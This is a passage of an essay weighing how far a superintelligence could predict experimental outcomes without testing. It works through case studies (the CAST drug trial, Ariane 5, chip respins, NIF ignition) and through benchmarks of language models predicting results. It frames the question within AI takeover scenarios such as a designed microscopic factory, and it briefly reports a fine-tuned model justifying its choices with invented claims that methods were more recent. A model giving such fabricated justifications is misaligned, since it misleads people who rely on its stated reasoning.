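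Astronomers reasoned much the same way about Uranus and Mercury. Each planet had departed from its calculated path, and an unseen body was a more plausible cause than a fault in Newton's law of gravitation, which had worked for over a century. Uranus was indeed being pulled by an unseen planet, Neptune, but Mercury's path differed because the law was wrong. Astronomers could tell the cases apart only by searching for the proposed planets. That took one night for Neptune and about fifty years for Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain Mercury's path, because a faint object beside the Sun is hard to see.

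A successful test can mislead because a prediction can come true by coincidence, as Percival Lowell's prediction of a planet beyond Neptune did. Lowell, an American astronomer, based it on small discrepancies that seemed to remain in the orbit of Uranus, and Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto fairly near the predicted place in 1930. In 1978, astronomers discovered Pluto's moon and used it to work out Pluto's mass, which was far too small to have caused the discrepancies. The Voyager 2 spacecraft measured Neptune's mass more accurately in 1989, and with the new value the discrepancies disappeared.

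### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system. Many survivors then have extra beats, in which the main pumping chambers contract too early. An extra beat can set off ventricular fibrillation, in which the chambers quiver and stop pumping blood. Doctors in the 1980s knew that survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. They had drugs that suppressed extra beats, and it seemed obvious to them that these drugs would save lives.

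The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) ran a pilot study of 500 patients, but it was too small to show any effect on deaths, so in June 1987 the institute began enrolling patients in a full trial at 27 centres. These patients had survived a heart attack in the previous two years and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with few or no symptoms.

The trial's design favoured the theory. NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* describes how doctors first gave every patient a drug and kept only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80%. By March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 patients had responded well enough. The researchers randomly assigned each of these patients to a drug or a placebo, without telling the patients or their doctors which.

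In April 1989 they stopped giving two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on those drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The final count, which NEJM Journal Watch summarised, was 63 deaths against 26:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
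|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The trial continued with the third drug, moricizine. In the first two weeks, 17 of 665 patients who took it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not, and the researchers stopped that part early too.

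Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, describe one way the drugs could have killed patients. The drugs slow the electrical wave that makes the heart contract. Muscle that has just fired cannot fire again until it recovers, so the wave is followed by a stretch of unresponsive muscle, whose length is the wave's speed multiplied by the recovery time. If the wave travels at 40 cm per second and the muscle recovers in a quarter of a second, the stretch is 10 cm long, and a wave that enters an 8 cm loop around a scar runs into unresponsive muscle and dies out. If a drug slows the wave to 24 cm per second, the stretch shrinks to 6 cm and the wave can circle the loop repeatedly, which can be fatal. Lane and Tinker mention other possible causes, including a build-up of the drug in the body, and nobody has established which one killed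 the patients.

### Earlier warnings

Some evidence of the danger existed before the trial. In 1980, the British cardiologist John Hampton and his colleagues tested a related drug, lorcainide, on patients who had just had a heart attack. He describes the study in an article for the James Lind Library. The drug suppressed serious rhythm disturbances, but 9 of the 48 patients who took it died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. If the drug had made no difference, chance would put nine or more of the ten deaths in the drug group less than 1% of the time. Hampton's team still attributed the difference to chance, partly because they had not set out to measure deaths. Several journals rejected their paper, which was not published until 1993.

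Other warnings came earlier. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that safety data from 1980 and 1985 linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in patients with heart disease. A 1983 systematic review of the trials found no evidence that drugs for correcting heart rhythm reduced deaths. Doctors kept prescribing them, and Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* cites one estimate that the drugs caused tens of thousands of premature deaths a year in the United States in the late 1980s.

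A better reasoner reading the same journals would probably have doubted the drugs by 1985. It might also have suspected the mechanism, since physiologists had described waves circling in heart muscle before the First World War. But it could not have worked out from theory alone whether this harm would outweigh the benefit of fewer extra beats, because that depended on the scars in thousands of individual hearts. The best evidence on that question came from earlier trials in which patients had taken the drugs, and the clearest result was in Hampton's unpublished paper.

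Philosophers disagree about what the case shows. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that it is a standard example for those who trust statistical evidence over reasoning from mechanisms, such as Jeremy Howick. Bennett Holman replies that the case does not fairly compare the two because drug companies' financial interests distorted the evidence. His objection applies less to the trial itself, in which well-informed doctors expected a benefit but patients died.

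Doctors may also have applied the result too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that they extended it from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence. After an experiment on one group of patients, doctors still have to judge which other patients the result applies to.

### Drugs in human trials

One famous failure says little about how often medical predictions fail. Drug companies' records are more informative, because analysts can count every drug that entered human trials. Phase I mainly tests safety and dose in a few dozen people. Phase II tests whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, analysed 10,954 development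 programmes from 2014 to 2023, each pairing one drug with one disease. Applied to 1,000 programmes entering Phase I, his rates give these results:

| Stage | Share that pass | Programmes left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 73 |
| Regulators' review | 91.8% | 67 |

About 93% of drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market for the disease in question, even though companies normally test them on cells and animals first. Phase II, the first serious test of whether a drug works, has the lowest pass rate. A more recent analysis, cited in Xtalks' *Clinical Trial Failures of 2026* (2026), puts overall success at around 5%.

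Some programmes in the 93% were dropped for reasons other than a wrong prediction about biology. Chancellor writes that a lack of market potential is a leading reason for dropping a drug. A company can also drop an effective drug because a competitor's works better. The Phase I pass rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, partly because companies began looking for signs of benefit earlier and abandoned weak drugs sooner.

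### Drugs designed with AI

If poor reasoning caused most of these failures, better computation should reduce them. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies passed Phase I over the latest three years, substantially more than comparable programmes without AI. The AI-enabled programmes did no better than the others in Phase II, and too few had finished Phase III to judge. ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis that found the same pattern in about two dozen AI-discovered molecules, with 80–90% passing Phase I and about 40% passing Phase II.

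Both samples are small, but the pattern makes sense. A molecule's chemistry largely determines whether it is safe enough to continue, and chemists have data on many molecules. Its benefit to patients also depends on whether its target drives the disease. Most of the programmes in Roland's sample used AI to design a molecule for a target that biologists already knew, so in those programmes AI had not helped predict whether the target drove the disease. If AI raised the Phase I rate to 75% and left Chancellor's other rates unchanged, 106 programmes in 1,000 would succeed instead of 67.

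The most advanced success is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that in two Phase III trials, 61.3% and 51.9% of patients had their skin improve by at least 90% after 16 weeks, compared with 5% and 4% on placebo. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that in a later trial it completely cleared the skin of over 35% of patients, more than 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, a rival drug. However, both drugs block the same protein, and Sotyktu's trials had already shown that doing so treats psoriasis. Zasocitinib's designers had to predict that their molecule would block the protein better.

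People also disagree about how much credit AI deserves. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) notes that Nimbus discovered zasocitinib by combining physics-based simulation with machine learning, and that there is no agreed definition of an AI-discovered drug. As of October 2026, US regulators had not fully approved any such drug. Some have failed badly. For example, the software company Schrödinger stopped developing SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths, according to IntuitionLabs.

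### Changes to websites

A website can test a change in days by showing it to a random half of its visitors. Ron Kohavi and colleagues, who ran such tests at Microsoft, reported in 2009 that only about a third of well-designed changes improved the measure they were meant to improve. Another third made no clear difference, and the rest made things worse. Kohavi later put the success rate at 10–20% for Google and for Bing, Microsoft's search engine, where engineers had already found many of the easy improvements.

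People also underestimated good ideas. In 2012, a Bing employee suggested a small change to ad headlines. Managers gave it low priority, and it waited more than six months until an engineer tested it. Revenue rose 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone.

These figures probably understate the designers' judgement a little, since a test can miss a small improvement. They are still striking, because the designers knew their product well, had years of data on their visitors, were predicting only a few weeks ahead, and were not held back by gaps in physics or biology.

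### What the record can show

Neptune's discovery is weak evidence of how often such predictions succeed, because successful predictions become famous much more often than failed ones. Nobody has counted all the bodies that astronomers predicted from orbital discrepancies. The drug and website figures are better evidence because they include the failures.

However, these counts understate how often predictions succeed, because people run tests mainly when they are unsure of the answer. No drug company runs a three-year trial to find out whether a tablet dissolves in water, so thousands of safe predictions are never counted. A planner who could choose among many plans might also stick to steps whose results are that easy to predict.

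The record is also limited to human predictions, and a better reasoner might do much better with the same data. Most newly designed protein binders used to fail, but better computation has already raised their success rate, so the early failures did not reflect a fixed limit.

Whether a superintelligence would have done better depends on why each prediction failed. Some failed because nobody had measured a necessary fact, and more intelligence would not have supplied it. Lowell could not have calculated Neptune's mass as accurately as Voyager 2 measured it, although he could have been more suspicious of such small discrepancies. Many Phase II failures probably had the same cause. If no existing data show whether blocking a certain protein slows a disease in people, a superintelligence would need new data too.

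Other failures came from misreading evidence that was already available. Hampton's team had seen nine deaths in one group and one in the other, and cardiologists could have read the 1983 review. A superintelligence presumably would not have made these mistakes, so they aren't evidence that it would need more experiments.

Vulcan belongs partly in each group. The German astronomer Heinrich Schwabe had watched the Sun on nearly every clear day since 1826, hoping to see a planet inside Mercury's orbit cross it, but he discovered the sunspot cycle instead. A better reasoner in 1859 would have treated Schwabe's failure to find a planet, and the tiny mass of Le Verrier's planet, as strong evidence against Vulcan. Finding the right explanation of Mercury's orbit was harder, because relativity drew on measurements of light and electricity that physicists had not yet made.

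Recognising that a prediction is doubtful can be enough to avoid a mistake. A doctor who doubted the heart drugs in 1985 could have stopped prescribing them. But doubt would not have been enough for someone whose plan required a drug that worked.

The website failures are the hardest to classify. A better reasoner might have predicted most of the new test results from patterns in the old ones, or visitors' reactions to each change may depend on details that nobody has recorded. The drug failures are also hard to classify. Companies usually know whether they dropped a drug because it did not work, caused harm or would not sell, but they rarely work out whether they could have predicted the problem from earlier data. So nobody can say what share of the 93% a superintelligence would have avoided.

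## Whether complex machines work the first time

Engineers have an advantage over drug companies because they can build a machine from parts they already understand, whereas a drug has to work in a body that nobody designed. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use space probes to show how much this can achieve. They point out that software engineers often write programs that don't quite work and then fix whatever is most broken, because each change costs little. Experimenting with space probes is very expensive, so engineers spend a long time getting the design exactly right. They also fit probes with general-purpose equipment that controllers can operate from Earth, so scientists can try new experiments without launching another spacecraft.

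### The Webb telescope

The James Webb Space Telescope is a complex machine that worked the first time. NASA launched it on 25 December 2021 to a region about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where no astronaut could repair it. The telescope was too wide for its rocket, so it travelled folded up and had to open in space. NASA had counted 344 single points of failure, meaning parts or steps that could each have ruined the mission by failing.

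If each of those 344 had worked with 99% probability, independently of the others, the chance that all of them worked would have been 3%. For a 95% chance that all of them worked, each would have to fail less than once in about 6,700 attempts.

Engineers got that reliability largely by testing on the ground. They unfolded the sunshield, five thin layers about the size of a tennis court, and repaired the tears they found. In 2017, they kept the telescope and its instruments in a giant vacuum chamber for about three months, near the temperatures they would face in space. They also exposed the spacecraft to the noise and vibration of a launch. In 2018, after one of these tests, screws and washers came loose from the sunshield's cover. The engineers who drew up the design had not noticed that this could happen, though a better reasoner might have noticed it from the drawings.

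The James Webb Space Telescope worked on its first flight, after engineers had tested its parts for years. Controllers also made some adjustments in space. They aligned the main mirror's 18 segments by looking at images of a star and moving each segment with small motors. The designers didn't have to predict exactly where the segments would end up after launch, only make sure that the motors could correct their positions.

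### An untested flight path

The first Ariane 5, a European rocket carrying four research satellites, swerved off course and broke up less than 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. Its guidance unit used software from the smaller Ariane 4, which had flown successfully. The software converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could not hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the value exceeded that limit and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason.

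The official inquiry found that nobody had tested the guidance unit on Ariane 5's planned flight path. A simulated flight on the ground could have revealed the fault. The engineers could also have found it by reading carefully, because they had both the software and the flight path, and a superintelligence would very likely have found it without this test. The failure also shows that a part's success in one machine is weak evidence that it will work in another.

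### Computer chips

Chip designers rely on some of the best simulation tools in engineering because they can't rewire a finished chip. A serious mistake forces them to correct the design and manufacture the chip again, called a respin. A chip that can go into production without a respin has achieved first-silicon success. Siemens, which sells software for checking designs, has surveyed engineers about first-silicon success for many years.

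| Survey | Projects with first-silicon success |
|---|---|
| Typical over the previous 20 years | about 30% |
| 2022 | 24% |
| 2024 | 14.4% |
| 2026 | 5% |

The first two figures come from Siemens' *Part 12* (2022) and the last two from Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). The long decline is hard to measure exactly because the survey began recruiting participants differently in 2024. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) warns against treating results from before and after that change as equivalent. The change doesn't affect the drop from 14.4% to 5%, but only 320 participants in 2026 worked on chips of this type, so the 5% represents about 16 people. Siemens also has a commercial interest in finding that designers need better tools.

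A chip that needs a respin may still do most of its job, so the survey doesn't mean that 95% of new chips are useless. Even so, such a low rate of first-time success is surprising, because computers can simulate the logic of a circuit exactly.

One reason is that designers can simulate only a tiny fraction of what a chip might do. A circuit with 100 memory cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years, and modern chips have billions of cells. Designers can sometimes prove mathematically, without checking each state, that a circuit will never fail in a particular way, but they first have to think of that failure.

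Logic errors were the leading cause of respins in 2022. Many of these errors came from specifications that were wrong, incomplete or changed during the project. Analogue circuits, which handle continuously varying signals instead of zeros and ones, caused respins in nearly half of designs with fewer than a million gates (the basic units of logic). In 2026, engineers also reported problems with power, timing, security and the software built into the chip.

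Harry Foster, who leads the survey at Siemens, says the data don't establish why success has fallen. His preferred explanation is that more failures now come from interactions between parts. According to Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), the finished product can fail under real operating conditions even if every block of the chip is correct and the software runs properly on an emulator.

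Commercial pressure also affects whether chips work the first time. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, an executive at the design-software company Cadence says some companies have gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring enough people to match. Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. A consultant in the same article says his team usually finds mistakes in error handling within two or three weeks, because the designers had run out of time to look for them.

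The low success rate therefore doesn't show how well chip designers could do if they had only one attempt. They already spend about half of each project checking the design, according to Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), but they would presumably spend longer if a respin were impossible. A superintelligence could do much more checking in the same time. It would be most likely to catch logic errors, since the whole design is in the computer before manufacture. Errors in analogue circuits would be harder to catch, because these circuits depend more on the exact physical properties of the finished chip.

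### The National Ignition Facility

Fusion researchers had to predict how matter behaves under conditions they could rarely create. At the National Ignition Facility in California, 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder. The resulting X-rays crush a capsule of hydrogen until its atoms fuse and release energy. The researchers wanted ignition, which means the fusion releases more energy than the lasers put in.

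The best simulations had predicted that the National Ignition Facility's designs would ignite, or at least that fusion would begin to heat the fuel substantially. Neither had happened by May 2012, when outside experts reviewed the project. *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall 2012) reports that the experiments scored about 0.1 on a scale where 1 corresponded to a million joules of fusion energy. The reviewers praised the lasers, targets and measuring instruments, which had worked even though the fuel did not behave as the models predicted.

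To make the simulations match the measurements, researchers had to adjust the strength of the simulated X-rays by up to 60%, without knowing why. Better data on how the capsule's material responds to heat and pressure reduced this unexplained adjustment to about 20%. But Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go* reports that, even with such corrections, the best experiments produced only 20% of the predicted energy yield.

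Small defects greatly reduced the yield of a fusion shot in March 2012, according to a later simulation. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023) include the results in their slides, *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*. In the simulation, a perfectly symmetrical capsule produced nearly 80 times as many neutrons as the real one did. On its own, the thin film that held the capsule in place cut the simulated yield by a factor of 15. A three-dimensional simulation that included the film, the capsule's rough surface and the uneven X-rays overestimated the real yield by only about 40%.

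This suggests that a better reasoner might have predicted much of the failure by simulating the film's effects before anyone fired a laser. However, the physicists did this calculation after years of experiments had given them an idea of which defects to include. The models of the time also could not accurately simulate how the laser beams interacted with the hot gas in the cylinder, so even a simulation that included every defect could have been wrong.

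The first ignition campaign at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) ended on 30 September 2012 without achieving ignition, according to Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* (2012). Several reviewers had expected ignition within a few years. By 2016, the government agency responsible for NIF was asking whether it could ever achieve ignition in its current configuration, according to the American Institute of Physics.

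In August 2021, a shot produced 1.35 million joules of fusion energy from 1.9 million joules of laser energy. The team repeated the same design several times and found that the result was extremely sensitive to small differences between shots, so they couldn't count on the design to perform well again.

### Forecasting the 2022 shot

The repeated shots showed how much the conditions varied. Kustowski and colleagues used them to build a forecasting method that combined simulation with measurements. They ran about 30,000 simulations of the capsule, varying eight quantities that are hard to measure directly, such as how unevenly the X-rays pressed on it. They then trained a neural network to imitate the simulations, because their next step needed about a million simulations and the full program was too slow to run that many.

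The researchers then used Bayesian updating to work out which values of the eight quantities best explained the measurements from each real shot. The results from the 2021 shot and its repeats showed how much each quantity tended to vary. For a new design, they ran a few dozen more simulations, adjusted the network to fit them, and calculated what would happen if it had the same variations as the old design.

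The team applied this method to a design with a thicker capsule and 2.05 million joules of laser energy. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), which runs the facility, gives the forecast probability of ignition as 50.2%, compared with 17.3% for the 2021 design. The slides give 48% and 7%. On 5 December 2022, the new design released 3.15 million joules and became the first to ignite. That was 2.3 times the 2021 record, within the team's predicted range of two to three times.

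Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success and It's Actually Working* reports a higher probability, 74%, from a later paper in *Science*. But the laboratory's director said only that the forecast had been "better than 50%" at the press conference a week after the shot, according to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*. The 74% probably comes from a later version of the model, so it's weaker evidence of what the team could predict in advance.

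One success after a forecast of about 50% is also weak evidence that the forecast was accurate. Kelli Humbird, a member of the team, said that one good prediction doesn't validate a model. According to the slides, later shots at the higher laser energy also agreed with the predictions, which is stronger evidence. The slides also describe using the method to compare untested designs and choose one that tolerates small defects.

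The facility's history best fits the view that experiments remain necessary but a better reasoner would need fewer of them. Simulations alone predicted success ten years too early, but simulations combined with data from past shots gave a useful forecast of a new design. According to the slides, the facility could fire only about ten full-scale shots a year. Nobody knows how many a superintelligence would have needed, but it could have started combining simulations with data from the early shots in 2012.

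Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so because its designers had left one nuclear reaction out of their calculations. The fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

### Two machines in a factory

Ordinary machines can also surprise the people who designed them. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) examines problems with two new machines for making circuit boards at a large computer manufacturer. One checked the tiny dots of solder paste on each board, and the other placed components on the dots.

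Factory workers had found 27 problems that were serious enough to repair and whose cause engineers had worked out. Five of these were already known before the machines reached the factory. The other 22 had surprised everyone. For each surprise, von Hippel and Tyre asked whether the information that could have prevented it already existed when the engineers designed the machine:

| Information that could have prevented the problem | Number of problems |
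|---|---|
| The designers had it but didn't use it | 10 |
| It existed in the factory, but the designers didn't have it | 5 |
| The machine's users created it later | 5 |
| Other people in the factory created it later | 2 |

Existing information could in principle have prevented 15 of the 22 surprises, or 68%. In one case, the designers knew that the factory used solder paste but tested the placing machine with adhesive tape, because using solder in the laboratory would have meant complying with costly safety rules. In the factory, components sometimes slid out of place because their legs landed on the side of a mound of paste.

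In another case, the placing machine's camera couldn't detect the metal patterns on light yellow boards. The designers had received only green samples and assumed that all boards were green. The factory workers knew that the colour varied but didn't know that this mattered to the designers.

Von Hippel and Tyre explain why such problems are easy to miss. A circuit board has a colour, weight, flexibility, chemical composition and many other properties, and almost any of them could cause trouble with some machine. Which ones matter depends on the design. The colour mattered only once the engineers chose a camera, and yellow was a problem only with the particular camera and lighting they chose. Running the machine in the factory tests many of these combinations at once, and engineers can learn from a breakdown where to look.

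A superintelligence could consider far more combinations than a team of engineers, so it would have had a good chance of preventing the 10 problems whose causes the designers already knew. Working out how a component slides on wet solder might still have required a measurement. It could have prevented some of the other 5 problems without an experiment, by asking the workers more questions or watching the factory.

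The remaining 7 are different because people changed what they did after the machines arrived. For example, engineers slightly thinned a protective film on the boards to solve an unrelated problem. The checking machine's laser then passed through the film and reflected off metal underneath, which made the machine's measurements unreliable. To prevent this, the designers would have had to predict other people's decisions or build a machine that could cope with a range of films.

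These numbers come from two machines at one company, so the 68% may not apply elsewhere. The study also leaves out problems that the designers foresaw and fixed before the machines reached the factory, so it doesn't measure how well they predicted problems overall.

### When first-try success is likely

These cases partly support the rule that machines usually work the first time if their parts are already well measured and usually don't if the parts are new. Webb had many new parts, but engineers measured them thoroughly before launch. The fusion capsules had to work under conditions researchers had barely measured, and fell far short of predictions. The robots and drones that learned to move in simulation were in between.

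Computer chips fit the rule less well. Manufacturers know individual transistors and standard blocks of logic well, but most new chips still have to be revised and manufactured again. The guidance software on Ariane 5 had also worked before, and the designers of the placing machine knew about solder. Knowing the parts separately was not enough in these cases, because the failures came from how the parts interacted or from conditions the parts had not faced before.

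Circuit board designers avoid many such failures by keeping each chip within the limits its manufacturer has tested. Von Hippel and Tyre list other ways to reduce surprises, such as adding safety margins, duplicating important components and using subsystems that have already worked in the field. A superintelligence could do all of this, and would probably be better than human engineers at noticing when two familiar parts might interact badly.

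The microscopic factory in *AGI Ruin* would be a hard case by this standard, because its parts would be new and would have to work together. A designer could test the parts first, as Webb's engineers did. This would make the complete machine much more likely to work on its first use, but it would require time and a laboratory.

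## How well current AI predicts experimental results

Researchers can test how well an AI system predicts experimental results by describing a finished experiment to a system that has never seen the result, asking what happened, and counting the correct answers. They have done this in several fields, mostly with language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and include everyday chatbots. They can't run a similar test on Ariane 5, because nobody can design the rocket again with a better reasoner to see whether it would catch the fault.

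### Physics, chemistry and biology

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these tests. Specialists wrote 405 questions about experiments in recent papers, half in biology and a quarter each in physics and chemistry. Each question describes how the scientists set up the experiment and what they measured, but not the result. One asks how two species of capuchin monkey compare at tolerating each other around food and at solving puzzles. Another asks by how many points a drug changes the score of rats' injured tendons on a standard scale of tissue damage after eight weeks. A third asks for the average time, in seconds, of the fastest part of a thin film's electrical response to light.

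To keep the models from seeing the answers, the team used only papers that first appeared after 31 March 2025 and turned off the models' web access. GPT-5.2 may still have learned from some of the papers, because OpenAI gives its knowledge cutoff as August 2025. A leak would have raised the scores, but they were still low.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The strongest included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy ranged from 14% for Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B to 26% for Gemini 3 Pro. Human scientists, three quarters of whom had doctorates, scored about 20%. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures only show how well models performed at the start of 2026.

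The scores depended heavily on the type of question:

| Type of question | Share of questions | Gemini 3 Pro | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose from three or four options | 40% | 36% | 27% |
| Describe the result in words | 32% | 22% | 22% |
| Give a number within an accepted range | 28% | 13% | 9% |

Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time with four options and 33% with three. The experts therefore did no better than guessing on the multiple-choice questions, and Gemini 3 Pro did only a little better. Nearly every model was less accurate when the team asked the same questions without the options.

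The written answers were marked strictly. For an experiment on fear in mice, a correct answer had to include seven separate findings about which nerve endings speed up or slow down the loss of fear. A forecaster with an 80% chance of getting each finding right, independently of the others, would get all seven only 21% of the time. With partial credit, Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on the written answers and the experts scored 36%.

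The human score is only a rough measure of what specialists can do. Sehwag and colleagues say they matched people to questions in their own fields, but their table of expertise lists zoology among the specialities of those who answered questions on quantum physics. In chemistry, the experts scored just 9%, compared with 26% for Gemini 3 Pro. On the other hand, one expert's published answer refers to figures in earlier papers, so some experts apparently consulted the literature, which the models could not do.

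### Knowing which predictions to trust

The experts were much better calibrated than the models, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. They rated each question from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was to predict the result without doing the experiment. They correctly answered about 5% of the questions they gave the lowest rating and about 80% of those they gave the highest. They were right only 20% of the time overall, so at most a quarter of the questions can have received the highest rating. If some experts came across the published results while reading, their accuracy on the top-rated questions would overstate their ability to predict.

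According to Sehwag and colleagues, the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. The detailed results are somewhat better for the stronger models. When Claude Opus 4.5 received background notes written by specialists, it was right 18% of the time at the second-lowest level of confidence and 35% at the highest. That difference is real, but it would not help a researcher much in deciding which experiments to skip.

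The models also did better on questions that the experts considered predictable, so some of these results are easier to foresee than others. But the models mostly failed to identify which ones.

The background notes raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. Part of this gain came from facts the models already knew. When the team quizzed each model on the notes and removed whatever it could already answer, accuracy usually fell. A reasoner that made full use of what it knew would not have needed these reminders, so some of the failures came from models using their knowledge poorly. Notes the models wrote themselves tended to make the predictions worse.

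Sehwag and colleagues also had another language model look for mistakes in the wrong answers, and it found flawed reasoning in 87% of them. That figure is weaker evidence, because a grader who knows an answer is wrong can usually find fault with its reasoning, even if nobody could have predicted the result.

### Choosing between two AI methods

A machine learning experiment usually consists of training a program on data and measuring how well it performs. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two methods would do better. For example, a model might be given descriptions of two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules and have to predict which succeeds more often. The researchers took pairs of methods from conference papers, kept only those compared on at least three standard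 tests, and counted the method that did better on more of the tests as the winner.

Researchers fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of methods and added a program that searched for related papers. This system picked the better-performing method in 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Each new pair included at least one method published after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024, and the search covered only papers from before then.

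Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 52%, and other leading models scored about the same. Wen and colleagues call this no better than random guessing, but their scoring makes it hard to tell. They asked each question twice, with the methods in opposite orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the winner both times. Tossing a coin each time would give a score of 25%. A score of 52% could come from a model that chose at random but picked the same method both times, or from one that had some ability to predict the winner but sometimes changed its answer when the order changed.

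The system reached 77% by training on old results, without any new experiments on the methods it was judging. The old papers contained useful information about which ideas would work, and the untuned models had not used it.

The team had five human experts vote on each of 45 hard pairs it chose from research on language models. The majority was right on 49% of the pairs, compared with 64% for the system. The difference is only seven pairs, so the size of the system's lead is uncertain. The experts tended to favour methods with complicated mathematics, even where these had failed.

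In the cleanest test, the system judged 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours trying out each idea. The system was right on 64% of the pairs, but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports that a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, scored 77% under the same strict scoring after being fine-tuned on thousands of pairs of ideas from public league tables. GPT-5 scored 61% without fine-tuning.

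Their main test gives less protection against leaks, because they did not restrict it to papers published after the models' training. The practice and test pairs also came from the same league tables and years, so the small model could have learned which types of method usually won in each. Its score fell to 46%, the same as GPT-5's, on 705 pairs from 2024 or later in other fields, such as speech and molecular properties. The team trained one version of the small model to explain its choices, and it began to justify them by claiming that a method was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

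### Predicting the size of an improvement

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) asked newer models for numerical predictions. The experiments were based on eight old programming competitions, with tasks such as predicting taxi fares or identifying dog breeds from photographs. Three models proposed 288 changes to middling solutions, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. The team ran the changes and kept 269 for analysis. Five models then read the code and the change and predicted the new score. No paper contained these results, but the models could have learned which tricks tend to work from old public discussions of the competitions.

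Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. Its predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in the results. The figures for GPT-6 Astra were 76% and 38%, and those for the weakest model, Kimi K3, were 69% and 13%. Under simple statistical assumptions, a researcher who tested only the change that Opus 5.5 ranked highest would on average get about 70% of the gain from the best change available.

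One competition asked entrants to predict which requests for a free pizza had succeeded. A proposed change used a column with the name of the person who gave the pizza. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted a huge improvement, presumably because a request has a giver's name only if it succeeded. It was badly wrong about a change to the dog breed program that kept part of the model simpler. It expected the score to get much worse, but the score improved by almost as much.

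Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimated the size of the changes. When the actual improvement was 2 units, where one unit is the typical spread of results in that competition, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. But any imperfect forecaster will look too cautious when judged this way, because the largest results are partly due to luck. A planner has only the prediction and needs to know how large a change to expect from it. The published figures imply that for each unit of change Opus 5.5 predicted, only about 0.8 units occurred on average (0.49 divided by 0.61, the slope of the team's fitted line). For Kimi K3, it was about 0.6. A planner who took the predictions at face value would therefore have overestimated the changes.

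More thinking improved the predictions of the strongest models. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for 35% of the variation at the lowest reasoning setting and 49% at the highest. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure rose from 28% to 38%. This is direct evidence that thought can partly replace new data, at least in small programming problems.

The test had no human participants, so nobody knows how an experienced engineer would have done. The team also ran each change only once. Training the same program twice can give slightly different scores, so some of the variation that the models failed to predict may have been chance.

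### Surveys and brain research

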